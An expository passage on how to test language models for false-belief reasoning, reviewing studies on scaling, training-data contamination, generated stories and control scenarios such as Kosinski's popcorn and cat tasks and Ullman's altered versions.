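Open-weight models allow better comparisons because their developers usually publish the size, the amount of training text and the kind of post-training. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), Trott, Taylor and colleagues gave 41 of these models the same 192 passages that Trott and Jones had used with text-davinci-002 in 2022. The models came from five families (Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5), and most families included versions with and without instruction tuning.

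For each passage, Trott and colleagues calculated

log odds = log p(start) − log p(end)

where p(start) is the probability that the model gave to the place where the character left the object, and p(end) the probability of the place where it is now. If the model takes account of what the character knows, the log odds should be higher when the character was out of the room during the move than when the character saw it. Trott and colleagues tested this separately for each model, allowing for the wording of the last sentence and the order in which the story mentions the two places. They also corrected for the fact that, with 41 tests, a few are likely to succeed by luck.

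Fourteen of the 41 models passed. On average, the models gave a higher probability to the right place in 56.4% of passages, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model reached 74.5%, roughly the same as text-davinci-002 and about eight percentage points below people.

Trott and colleagues then asked which properties of a model predicted its accuracy. A model with ten times as many parameters scored about eight percentage points higher. Neither instruction tuning nor the number of tokens in the training text had a detectable effect. The three properties together explained 44% of the variation between models, so other factors accounted for more than half of it.

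This supports a role for scale in false-belief tests, but it makes scale an unlikely explanation for the improvement in 2022. On these passages, text-davinci-002 was 13 points ahead of davinci when the model's most likely word counted as its answer. At eight points for every tenfold increase in size, a 13-point gain would require a network about 40 times as large as GPT-3, with some seven trillion parameters. The calculation is rough, because it extends a trend from much smaller models and the two studies counted answers slightly differently. Even so, a modest, unannounced increase in size would not explain a gap this large.

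The best performer was OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, less than a tenth of the supposed size of text-davinci-002. It also beat the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Something in the training must make up for the difference in size. It was apparently not instruction tuning, since the 13-billion-parameter model was among the best both with and without it.

The result for training text is harder to interpret. Models in one family usually learn from much the same text, and families that differ in the amount of text also tend to differ in its quality and in the design of the network. Five families are too few to separate these effects well. The analysis also did not detect an effect of instruction tuning. This doesn't show that there is none, but the comparison is better than the one for training text because four of the families include models with and without instruction tuning. Trott and colleagues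 did not separately test reinforcement learning or the training on code that came with text-davinci-002.

They also found that most of the models, like text-davinci-002 before them, were more likely to name the object's old place after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", whether or not John had seen the move. Larger models showed this effect more strongly. People show it too, and about half of the models showed it more strongly than people did. Every model responded less than people to whether John had seen the move. Larger models are therefore better at following what characters know, and also more inclined to treat the word "thinks" as a sign that the character is wrong.

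Trott and colleagues left out the leading commercial models of 2026, which might well do better, because their makers do not disclose enough about how the models were trained.

### Learning from the prompt

Sheng Lu and colleagues have argued that emergent abilities are mostly not separate abilities. As Krakauer and colleagues summarise this line of argument, larger models are better at in-context learning, which means working out what to do from examples in the prompt, and instruction tuning makes them better at following requests. Both improvements are predictable. A jump in arithmetic or logic would then show only that the model had become able to use the prompt.

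The argument is attractive for GPT-3 because the later versions were plainly better at following prompts. If it is right, an untuned model should catch up with a tuned one once the prompt includes enough solved examples, because the examples substitute for instruction tuning. Ye and colleagues found this for some tasks. Three examples greatly improved davinci's answers when it had to label names or parts of speech, where the difficulty was largely in understanding what form the answer should take, but examples did little for tasks that required an inference.

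False-belief questions seem to belong with the second group. Davinci got no more than 60% of the belief questions right, even though Sap and colleagues had given it solved examples. The untuned OLMo 2 model, by contrast, reached the top score in the 2026 study with neither instruction tuning nor examples. In-context learning may explain many of the jumps that Wei and colleagues catalogued, but it does not explain these results.

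### Did other abilities rise at the same time?

Researchers reported several other untrained abilities in the same models. Krakauer and colleagues list claims about numbers, analogies and legal reasoning. If many abilities improved with the same release, an improvement in one of them does not need its own explanation.

Analogies are the best-known case. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that text-davinci-003 did as well as or better than college students on several kinds of analogy problem. In one kind, the prompt shows "a b c d" changing to "a b c e", and the model has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell later altered such problems, for example by reordering the alphabet. People still did well, but the GPT models' scores fell sharply. The false-belief tests showed a similar pattern, with high scores on new items of a familiar type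 and much lower scores after a change that hardly affects people.

Errors can appear and disappear in the same way. Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Kosinski gave language models puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. Larger GPT-3 models gave the quick wrong answer more often than smaller ones. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released two days after text-davinci-003, mostly answered correctly. A tester who stopped at text-davinci-003 could have concluded that human-like intuition emerges with scale, and one who treated ChatGPT as the same version could not have explained the difference.

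Kosinski's by-product explanation implies that skill with language should have risen as well, so a general rise is consistent with it. Language skill did rise between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. At the next version, Kosinski's February score rose from 70% to 93%, but Ye and colleagues found hardly any improvement on ordinary language tasks. Their tasks may have been too easy to show a gain, since the models were already scoring above 80% on some of them. But a general rise fits more ordinary explanations equally well, such as that the newer models had become better at keeping track of any story.

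To tell these apart, a tester needs a second set of questions that match the belief questions in everything except the belief, and should compare how much scores rise on each set. Suppose a new version gains 30 points on questions about what John thinks, and 28 points on equally hard questions about where the cat was earlier in the story. Only two points of the gain could then come from anything to do with beliefs, provided that neither set of scores is close to zero or 100%. Sap and colleagues came closest to this comparison for the 2022 versions, and they found a rise only on the questions about facts.

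## Keep the test out of the training data

Another possible cause of the 2022 rise is that OpenAI trained the later versions on material like the test. Testers usually respond that the model had no training examples. That can mean that the prompt contained no solved examples, that nobody tuned the model on the task, that the training text contained no copies of the test items, or that it contained nothing similar to them.

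| Claim | Can a tester check it for a closed model? | Can a tester check it if the developer published the parameters and all training data? |
|---|---|---|
| No solved examples in the prompt | Yes, the tester writes the prompt | Yes |
| No tuning on the task | No, the developer's post-training data is secret | Yes |
| No copies of the items in the training text | No, but new items make copies unlikely | Mostly, by searching the text |
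| Nothing similar in the training text | No | No, a search can find similar passages but cannot show that there are none |

An open-weight model is often little better than a closed one for this purpose. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, give the examples of OPT and LLaMA, two Meta models whose parameters researchers could download but whose training data Meta had not released. They use the term "task contamination" for training data that includes solved examples of a task, even if the test items have not leaked. A model trained on such data does not count as "zero-shot" on that task in their stricter sense of the term.

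For text-davinci-003 and Kosinski's stories, the first claim is true and the third very likely is. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the second is true. The fourth is almost certainly false, and Kosinski himself calls earlier exposure to somewhat similar tasks "inevitable".

### New stories from writers who do not know the hypothesis

The simplest protection is to write new items. Kosinski reports that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories in August 2021, and that the models' developers had collected their training data before September 2021. Those dates would allow an overlap of a few weeks. Li and Flanigan took more precise cutoff dates from OpenAI's documentation: October 2019 for text-davinci-001, and June 2021 for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The stories are therefore about two months newer than the pre-training text of the version that scored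 93%. Kosinski's statement seems wrong for BLOOM, whose training text may run to August 2022 by Li and Flanigan's dates, but BLOOM scored too low for this to matter.

These cutoff dates cover pre-training only. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 seventeen months after June 2021 and could have used newer text in post-training.

A new story can also closely resemble an old one. Kosinski's popcorn story has the same parts as the Smarties test. If a model had learned from retellings of that test to answer with whatever is written on the label, it would also pass a new story of this kind.

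Using writers who do not know the hypothesis protects against a different problem, which is that someone who hopes the model will pass may unknowingly choose stories that suit it. But these writers still work from the researcher's instructions, so they tend to reproduce the same template. This protection is also hard to maintain. Kosinski changed the tasks in June and November 2023 in response to reviewers, after his preprint had started a lively debate.

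New test items can also end up in training data once they are published. In 2026, Trott and colleagues chose their older passages partly because they had written them from scratch, which reduces the risk of contamination. This reasoning held for text-davinci-002 in 2022, but by the time they tested models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, the original study had been public long enough for developers to have collected its passages. The models' low average score suggests that most had not memorised the answers, but a high score from one of them would be harder to interpret.

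### Comparing tests from before and after the cutoff

A model's cutoff date lets researchers check for contamination without access to the training text. If contamination raises scores, a model should do better on tests published before its cutoff than on equally hard tests published afterwards. Li and Flanigan tried this with 12 models, including davinci and the three later GPT-3 versions, on 16 classification tasks published between 2009 and 2023. One task is to decide whether a film review is favourable.

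This gave them 192 pairs of a model and a task. In 136 pairs the task was older than the end of the model's data collection, and in 56 it was newer. For each pair they checked whether the model beat the majority baseline, the score for always giving the most common answer. For example, if 60% of the reviews in a task are favourable, always answering "favourable" scores 60%.

Models beat the baseline significantly more often on the older tasks, with or without solved examples in the prompt. Li and Flanigan then looked at the 51 model-task pairs among the newer tasks in which the model had not produced an example of the task when asked for one. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of these pairs, text-davinci-001 on a set of news sentences published in 2021. This may not be a real exception, since OpenAI probably released that version in January 2022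 and could have used later data in post-training.

One objection is that newer tests might be harder. Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be difficult for language models and checked how well models did on each remaining task after fine-tuning. The year of publication explained only 0.1% of the variation in those scores. This answers most of the objection, but a task with unusual categories may be hard to work out from a prompt even if it is easy to learn from thousands of examples.

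They also asked the models to write training examples for each task. If a model could do so, they counted the task as possibly contaminated, even if the example did not match a real one. Their results for the GPT-3 versions increase along with Kosinski's scores, although none of the tasks concerned false beliefs.

| Version | End of pre-training data | Tasks for which it could write examples | False-belief tasks solved, February 2023 |
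|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | October 2019 | 3 of 16 | about 30% |
| text-davinci-002 | June 2021 | 7 of 16 | 70% |
| text-davinci-003 | June 2021 | 13 of 16 | 93% |

Li and Flanigan conclude that task contamination probably caused much of the improvement across GPT-3 versions on many tasks. The evidence in the middle rows is less clear. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 have the same cutoff date, so newer pre-training text cannot explain why text-davinci-003 could write examples for almost twice as many tasks. OpenAI may have added such examples in post-training, or text-davinci-003 may just have been better at following instructions. Davinci wrote no examples because it could not follow the instruction, so the method partly measures how well a model follows instructions.

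Between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, average scores rose on tasks published before 2021 and fell on those published later. This second piece of evidence is harder to explain by a general improvement in following prompts, which should have helped with both groups of tasks.

A few examples in the training data might be enough to raise a model's score. Two smaller models, Alpaca and Vicuna, were made by fine-tuning LLaMA on small datasets that Li and Flanigan could search. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and Vicuna scored 10.6 points higher than LLaMA on that task. Alpaca's data contained eight labelled film reviews, and Alpaca gained 14.6 points on the film-review task. But Alpaca's largest gain, 24.2 points, came on a task for which Li and Flanigan found no examples, so fine-tuning also raises scores in other ways.

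The ToMi stories date from 2019 and were public well before the cutoff of the later GPT-3 versions, so, as with any old test, the answers could have leaked into the training data. Leaked answers should have raised scores on the questions about beliefs as well as those about facts, but Sap and colleagues found improvement only on the questions about facts. Contamination therefore seems to have done little to raise scores on the belief questions, which are the ones that matter here.

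### Can items leak through the company's servers?

To test a closed model, a researcher has to send the test items to the company that runs it. The company can store them, and OpenAI used some of its customers' requests to train its instruction-following models. Li and Flanigan suspect that FOMC items ended up in training data this way. FOMC is a set of sentences from the US central bank that a model must classify by their stance on monetary policy. It appeared in 2023, after the GPT-3 cutoff dates, yet the later GPT-3 versions did well on it and could write examples of the task. The paper that introduced FOMC reports testing it on GPT-3 models.

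The timing makes this explanation doubtful for at least text-davinci-002, which could also write FOMC examples. OpenAI released that model in March 2022, so the creators would have had to send their sentences well before they published them. A model trained on enough financial news could probably generate such a sentence anyway.

Hu and colleagues call the general problem "training away". A company sees where its model fails, adds those cases to the training data, and releases an update that passes. Hu and colleagues compare this to a multiplication program that looks up its answers in a table. Each time it fails, someone adds the missing product, so it makes fewer mistakes without learning to multiply. Writing new items does not solve the problem, because the company has them once a researcher sends them to its model. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend models that researchers can download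 and that do not change between tests.

Kosinski's stories could have leaked in this way if he sent them to an earlier version before OpenAI finished text-davinci-003. The leak would have been only partial, because his prompts do not include the right answer and OpenAI's staff or contractors would have had to supply it. The risk is greater for GPT-4, because Kosinski tested its June 2023 version four months after his preprint appeared. He changed the tasks again that November, and the June model cannot have been trained on the new wording.

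A tester can reduce the risk by sending the whole battery to every version only once, all on the same day, and by holding back some stories for the next release. Recording the date and the company's data policy on that date also helps, although an outsider cannot check whether the company followed it.

### Private tests, marker strings and text searches

Researchers can also keep their items off the open web. Li and Flanigan cite a 2023 paper by Alon Jacovi and colleagues, "Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text." A program that collects web pages for training cannot read the items in an encrypted file. The owners of a fully private test publish only the scores, so nobody else can look for faulty items, such as the wrong answers that Sap and colleagues had to remove from ToMi.

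Private items can influence a model even if no developer reads them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated use of the same private items as one way information about a test reaches a model. Suppose a developer submits 50 variants of a model and releases the one with the highest score. Some of that variant's lead will be luck on those items, so its score will overstate its ability.

A marker string is a long random sequence of characters that the makers of a test put in every file. Developers can delete any document that contains it before they train a model. A tester can also give a trained model the first half of the string, and if the model completes it, the training text almost certainly contained a marked file. The method depends on developers cooperating and on people copying the marker along with the test items, which a newspaper article that retells the popcorn story will not do.

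Researchers who have access to the training data can search it for the test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough search that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. It looked for identical stretches of text, near-duplicates, and tasks with the same meaning, using the full wording of each task but not the reference answers. Comparing these tasks is manageable because there are only about five million possible pairs, but it would not be feasible to judge meaning this way across a whole pre-training dataset with trillions of tokens.

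Large searches therefore rely on matching words, and this is easy to defeat. According to *BAITBENCH*, word matching misses paraphrased items and items that reach the training text through other datasets derived from the test. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) reports that it also misses translations. These altered copies still help the model. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports experiments in which altered or partly hidden test examples raised scores almost as much as clean examples from the same field. It also reports that larger models were more sensitive to contamination than smaller ones, which makes it harder to show that an ability emerges with scale.

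Without the training data, testers have to look for traces of the test in the model. If the model gives a test item an unusually high probability, the item may have been in the training text, but ordinary sentences also get high probabilities. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) describes findings that the values for seen and unseen texts overlap heavily in modern models, and that small changes of wording can reverse the result. *Beyond the Black Box* notes that reinforcement learning makes detection even harder because it changes the probabilities these methods depend on. Failing to find traces is therefore weak evidence that a score can be trusted, though finding them can be a reason to doubt it.

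### Stories generated by a program

If a program writes the stories, a tester can have thousands of new ones for every release. ToMi's program could use only a few kinds of event. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents a more flexible program called ExploreToM.

A language model first proposes a setting, with characters, rooms, objects and conversation topics. The program then builds a plot from a fixed list of actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a fact in private. The researchers wrote rules for how each action changes the situation and what each character knows about it. If Beth salts an apple while Diane watches in secret, the program records that Diane knows about the salt and that Beth does not know she was seen. It works out the questions and answers from this record, without a language model. In a check of 100 questions,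 a human reader agreed with 99% of the answers.

ExploreToM also searches for stories that a chosen model gets wrong. It extends each plot by a few actions at a time and prefers plots with a low value of

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

where g(s) is the share of questions about story s that the model answers correctly. The second term is h(s) = 0.1 × (1 − d), where d is the share of 50 random continuations that would meet the tester's requirements, such as a certain number of characters. The search thus favours plots that are hard for the model and likely to end up in the required form.

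On the hardest groups of stories, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters correctly answered 0% of the questions about a single character's beliefs, and GPT-4o correctly answered 9%. Newer models have since replaced both. The figures are also a poor guide to how often these models would fail on ordinary stories, because the search kept the stories on which they failed. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 9% to 77% depending on which actions the plots contained. In a mixed sample that included questions about what one character thinks another believes, it scored 61% on stories chosen to be hard for it, 68% on those chosen to be hard for Llama, and 74% on those chosen to be hard for a third model, Mixtral.

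If a tester compares text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on stories chosen because text-davinci-002 gets them wrong, text-davinci-003 will probably score higher even if it is no better overall. The tester should choose the stories using a model outside the comparison, or by plot alone.

Many of the failures were on questions that don't require keeping different people's beliefs apart. Sclar and colleagues separated questions whose answer depends on which character is asked about from questions that every character would answer the same way. GPT-4o got 58% of the first kind right but only 37% of the second, which still require it to follow the events.

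A program that generates stories avoids copied items but not similar ones, since all its stories follow the same rules. Anyone can also use it to produce training data. Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 79,700 combinations of story, question and answer, using ExploreToM's own stories. The model's score on ToMi rose from 68% to 95%, even though a search of the training data for copies of ToMi would have found nothing wrong.

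### Training on the task

Developers often have good reasons to train on material that resembles a test. They want models to answer questions, so they include questions and answers in the training data. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) argues that this practice is legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but distorts comparisons between models.

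They tested 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, all of which their developers described as having only pre-training. One test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and the other was GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. To compare older and newer models fairly, they fitted the equation

A = α max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

Here A is accuracy, C is the computation used in pre-training, cₑ is the point at which scores begin to rise above the chance level r, and ε is random error. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. θ, the number of interest, is the advantage of newer models over older ones that used the same amount of computation.

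Newer models scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematical problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant. Models with more pre-training computation still did better, so the fine-tuning had not made all the models perform alike.

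They also produced the advantage artificially by fine-tuning only some of the older models on the practice material. Those models gained 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Fine-tuning all the models further on the practice material removed the difference.

Another experiment helps to distinguish the effect of practice from that of leaked questions. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage when scored by the probabilities they gave to the possible answers, but they led by 11 or 12 points when the same questions were presented as multiple choice. Memorised questions should have helped in both formats, so it is more likely that the newer models had become better at multiple choice. Text-davinci-003 showed the same pattern on SocialIQa, where its lead over text-davinci-002 was large only when it had to answer with a letter.

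The study also gives a reason to be careful with the term "pre-trained", because the developers of several models, including Qwen and an earlier OLMo, had put instruction data into the pre-training text. The untuned OLMo 2 model that matched text-davinci-002 on false-belief passages may therefore have had more training in answering questions than the term suggests.

Practice also lowered the apparent point of emergence. On MMLU, the older models began to rise above chance at about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations of pre-training. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they did so at 5.6 × 10²⁰, less than a twentieth of that. So an ability that is absent from a small model, in Wei and colleagues' sense, can appear after a little practice without any increase in size.

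For false beliefs, the equivalent method would be to fine-tune all the versions on the same ExploreToM stories and then compare them on a different test. OpenAI has withdrawn the 2022 versions, so this can no longer be done with them, but it would work for open-weight models. The comparison would show whether one version learns the task better than another, but not whether a model had the ability without training, so a tester should also record the scores before fine-tuning.

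### Is exposure the cause of the ability?

Kosinski does not regard all exposure to similar stories as a flaw. He suggests that a model learns theory of mind as a by-product of training on stories about people with mistaken beliefs, much as children seem to learn it from such stories. Removing all similar text from the training data would therefore remove the supposed cause. He adds that a model could not pass the reversed stories and true-belief controls just by recalling old answers.

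This is a reasonable reply, but it doesn't distinguish between two kinds of text. A novel in which someone misunderstands a letter describes a false belief, while a psychology textbook that explains the Smarties test gives both the question and the answer. If the ability comes from novels, it is a by-product of learning language, but if it comes from textbooks, the model has been trained to pass the test, even though nobody at OpenAI planned it.

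There is some evidence on the first possibility. If ordinary text were enough, models trained on more of it might do better, but Trott and colleagues found no detectable effect of the amount of text among their 41 models. Sclar and colleagues suggest this is because few stories require a reader to keep different characters' beliefs apart. They generated random plots with ToMi's three kinds of action, and in at least 78% of them every character had the same beliefs about everything the questions covered. Novels are not random plots, so the share in ordinary text may be quite different.

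Sclar and colleagues also fine-tuned five models on sets of stories in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% had at least one question that required theory of mind. The models needed a high share of such stories to score well on ToMi. This partly supports Kosinski, because exposure to differing beliefs improved the models more than exposure to stories in general. But these models trained directly on questions and answers, so the experiment is more like studying a textbook than reading a novel.

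The improvement was also uneven. The model that gained 27 points on ToMi gained 6 on BigToM, another set of belief stories, and none on FANToM, which uses long conversations. Its FANToM score was below 1% before and after fine-tuning. Sclar and colleagues attribute the FANToM result to length, because its items can exceed 1,000 tokens and they had fine-tuned the model on texts of at most 300 tokens. That may be right, but a model that had learned to track beliefs in general should have improved at least a little.

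A direct test would compare two models of the same size, trained from the start on nearly the same text. The developer would remove all false-belief tests and discussions of them from one model's text, and an equal amount of unrelated material from the other's. If both models did equally well on new stories, Kosinski's explanation would become much more plausible. If only the model trained on the tests and discussions passed, the ability would seem to have been taught by accident.

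## Add controls that rule out shortcuts

New stories prevent a model from repeating an answer it has already seen, but the model can still use a simple rule that happens to give the right answer. A model that tracked the facts and always treated the character's belief as false would have solved all 40 tasks in Kosinski's February 2023 preprint. The reversed versions would not have revealed this shortcut, because the character's belief is false in those too.

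ChatGPT made this mistake in 2023. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, asked it where Natalie would look for her ring, and it correctly answered box A. They then took out the sentences in which she leaves the room and comes back. ChatGPT still answered box A and explained that Natalie had not seen Michal move the ring, though nothing in the story now kept her from seeing it. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from his owner.)

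### A complete task from Kosinski's final battery

In 2023 Kosinski revised his stories in response to reviewers and added true-belief controls. His final battery still has 40 tasks, but each now has eight scenarios: a false-belief story, three controls and the reversed versions of all four.

In the final version of the popcorn task, a bag holds popcorn and no chocolate but is labeled "chocolate" and not "popcorn". Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before, and reads the label without looking inside. Kosinski gave the model one of two unfinished passages to complete. In the first, Sam opens the bag and can clearly see that it is full of something, and the model has to fill in what. In the second, she phones a friend to say that she has just found a bag full of something. The first passage tests whether the model can identify what is in the bag, and the second tests what it predicts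 Sam will believe.

The table shows the four scenarios before reversal. The last column gives the share of 1,000 completions, at a temperature of 1, in which the June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave the right answer about Sam's belief.

| Scenario | Change to the story | What is in the bag | What Sam believes | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | None | Popcorn | Chocolate | 100% |
| Open container | Sam looks inside before she reads the label | Popcorn | Popcorn | 88.5% |
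| Correct label | The label says "popcorn" | Popcorn | Popcorn | 99.7% |
| Informed protagonist | A cousin phones Sam to say that the bag holds popcorn, and Sam believes her | Popcorn | Popcorn | 99.6% |

Swapping popcorn and chocolate throughout gives the other four scenarios. Each of the eight scenarios has two prompts, so the task has 16 prompts. The whole battery has 640.

Each control removes a different reason for Sam to be wrong, so a shortcut that works in one scenario is likely to fail in another. Here is how four simple rules would do on the question about Sam's belief:

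| Rule | False belief | Open container | Correct label | Informed protagonist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The character is always wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| The character believes the label | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| The character knows what is in the bag | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Name the snack mentioned last | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Counting words does not help either, because every scenario mentions popcorn and chocolate equally often. A more elaborate rule could still work, such as going by the label unless Sam looks inside or someone tells her what the bag holds. But the false-belief story says that Sam does not "look inside", so a model would need to do more than react to that phrase. A rule that tracks what Sam has seen and heard is also much closer to what the test is meant to measure.

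The transfer tasks have similar controls. In one control for the story about John's cat, John watches Mark move the cat. In another, Mark tells John about the move by phone, and John believes him. In a third, Mark takes the cat out of the basket, plays with it and puts it back. A model that always says John will look where he left the cat passes the third control but fails the first two. GPT-4 gave the right answer to all three in every completion.

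### How the controls changed the scores

The revised stories alone lowered the score of text-davinci-003 from 90% to 60%. One reason may be that the original cat story ended by saying that John does not know what happened while he was away, which comes close to giving the answer. The final version says only that he comes home and wants to play with the cat. Kosinski also dropped the prompts with the words "thinks" and "believes", which can hint that a character is mistaken.

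With the true-belief controls, the score of text-davinci-003 fell again, from 60% (24 of 40 tasks) to 20% (8 tasks). The model got at least one control prompt wrong in two thirds of the tasks it had seemed to solve. But a single slip among 16 answers is enough to fail a task, so not all of these failures show that the model was using a shortcut.

Text-davinci-002 solved 70% of the original tasks but 5% of the final ones. GPT-4's score fell less, from 95% to 75%, and on the final tasks it solved 90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks. But Kosinski gave the original tasks to the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and the final ones to the June version.

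The controls also change when most of the improvement seems to have happened. On the original tasks, text-davinci-003 was already close to the top in November 2022. On the final battery, text-davinci-002 solved two tasks, text-davinci-003 eight, and GPT-4 thirty, so most of the improvement came in 2023. ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, from March 2023, did no better than text-davinci-003.

Across the 11 models Kosinski tested, scores on the contents and transfer tasks have a correlation of 0.98. He takes this as a sign that the models use a single ability, such as detecting false beliefs, for both. But the correlation could be just as high if newer models were better at following any story, and several of the 11 scored zero on both tasks.

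### Ullman's altered stories

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, had written his own controls before Kosinski added these. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, posted in February 2023, he took the popcorn and cat stories from Kosinski's preprint and changed each in four ways, so that the character no longer had a good reason to hold the false belief. He then gave the altered stories to text-davinci-003 with Kosinski's original belief prompts.

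The table gives the probability of "chocolate" in the popcorn stories and of the cat's first location in the cat stories. These answers are right in the two original stories and wrong in all the others. The direct prompt contains "believes" or "thinks", while the indirect one is about what Sam loves eating or where John will look.

| Story | Direct prompt | Indirect prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Popcorn story, original | 99% | 82% |
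| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and Sam believes her | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| Cat story, original | 98% | 98% |
| The containers are a glass chest and a transparent plastic box | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers instead of in them, and John looks around the room | 97% | 74% |
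| Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat, and John believes him | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

The model gave the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one in 15 of the 16 altered cases. The exception was the indirect prompt about the transparent bag, where "popcorn" had a probability of 58%. The model made similar errors when Ullman kept the containers opaque but had the cat's tail stick out of the box.

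In an earlier version of the paper, Ullman had reported a failure on this prompt as well. He later found that he had typed two spaces instead of one before "Sam finds the bag". The extra space raised the probability of "chocolate" by 17 points to 53%, which made it the more likely answer and turned a pass into a fail. A tester should try each story with small differences in layout, and should not draw strong conclusions from a result where the two answers have similar probabilities.

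The altered stories are most informative when compared with the originals. On the indirect prompt, the transparent bag lowered the probability of "chocolate" from 82% to 36%, so the model reacted to the change, but the friend's advice lowered it by only one percentage point. On the direct prompts, none of the changes made much difference, which fits the bias towards false beliefs that Trott and colleagues found after the word "thinks".

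Text-davinci-003 passed some true-belief stories in Kosinski's February preprint. It changed its answer correctly when Sam opened the bag and looked in, and when John watched Mark move the cat. It did worse when it had to infer that the character knew the truth, and when a friend told Sam the truth outright.

Some of Ullman's stories are better controls than others. If Sam can neither read the label nor see into the bag, she has no reason to expect chocolate or popcorn, so "chocolate" is a poor answer but neither word is clearly right. Ullman also gave no figures for human performance, so his claim that the changes are trivial for people rests on his own judgement and on research about what young children understand.

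### Shapira and colleagues' larger test

Eight stories are too few to estimate how often a model fails, so Shapira and colleagues applied Ullman's alterations to as many of Kosinski's original stories as they could. They also added ordinary true-belief versions of the contents stories. One of them wrote each new story and another checked it. The set, Adv-CSFB, has 183 questions, 110 for contents stories and 73 for transfer stories.

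| Version | Questions answered correctly | Stories with every question answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 76% | 53% |
| text-davinci-003 | 79% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 70% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 57% |

The rise across versions almost disappears on this set. Text-davinci-003 is only three points ahead of text-davinci-002 by question, and GPT-4 is slightly behind both. These averages hide large changes in opposite directions. On Kosinski's original transfer stories, GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly. It also got 83.3% right when someone had told the character about the move. But text-davinci-002 did better on the other three alterations:

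| Alteration to the transfer story | text-davinci-002 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The containers are transparent | 66.7% | 0% |
| The object is on the containers instead of in them | 71.4% | 0% |
| The question is about the person who moved the object | 93.8% | 68.8% |

Guessing between the two places would get half of these questions right. GPT-4 scored 0%, which means it consistently gave the answer that would be right in the standard story, so it may have learned the standard pattern more firmly than the older version had. Each alteration has only about a dozen examples, but a few odd stories could not explain a fall from two thirds to zero.

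Shapira and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the failures. People seldom write down what is obvious, such as John seeing the cat at once, so a model trained on their writing may predict a surprise instead. Instruction tuning may also teach a model to treat every detail in a request as relevant, and so to use a label mentioned in the story even when Sam cannot read it. The test format may also have lowered the newer models' scores, because they had to choose from a list and sometimes answered "both" or "none of the above".

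Shapira and colleagues also rewrote 30 ToMi stories as unfinished sentences to match the form of Kosinski's prompts. Unlike his original set, ToMi mixes true-belief and false-belief stories. Text-davinci-003 correctly answered every question about where the object was, but only 61.6% of those about where a character would look. Even when questions about what one character thinks another believes were excluded, it answered every remaining question correctly in just 21% of the stories, compared with 87% of Kosinski's. ToMi's stories also contain more distractions, so the mixture of true and false beliefs probably accounts for only part of this gap.

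GPT-4 solved 75% of Kosinski's final tasks but failed every question about transparent containers in Shapira and colleagues' transfer stories. The main difference is in the controls. In Kosinski's controls, the character looks into the bag, watches the move or hears about it from someone. In the stories with glass chests, the model has to infer that a person who walks into the room will see where the cat is.

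### How much should a few failures count?

Ullman argues that a telling failure should count for more than a high average. Suppose a machine correctly answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, then fails completely on 213 × 261. It scored over 99%, but it would be wrong to conclude that it learned to multiply. The failure suggests that it memorised the small products, because a general method would also work for larger numbers. Ullman also thinks researchers should start from a strong presumption that a model has no theory of mind, since people readily see minds where there are none.

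Kosinski gives three replies. First, Ullman picked two of the 40 tasks and wrote eight stories that the model failed, and a few failures do not show that the model can solve no tasks, or what share it can solve. Second, even a well-designed experiment cannot prove that an ability is absent. Third, a model can fail for reasons unrelated to theory of mind, just as children from poor families failed an intelligence test item because they didn't know what a regatta was. Text-davinci-003 might have failed the stories about transparent containers because it did not understand transparency.

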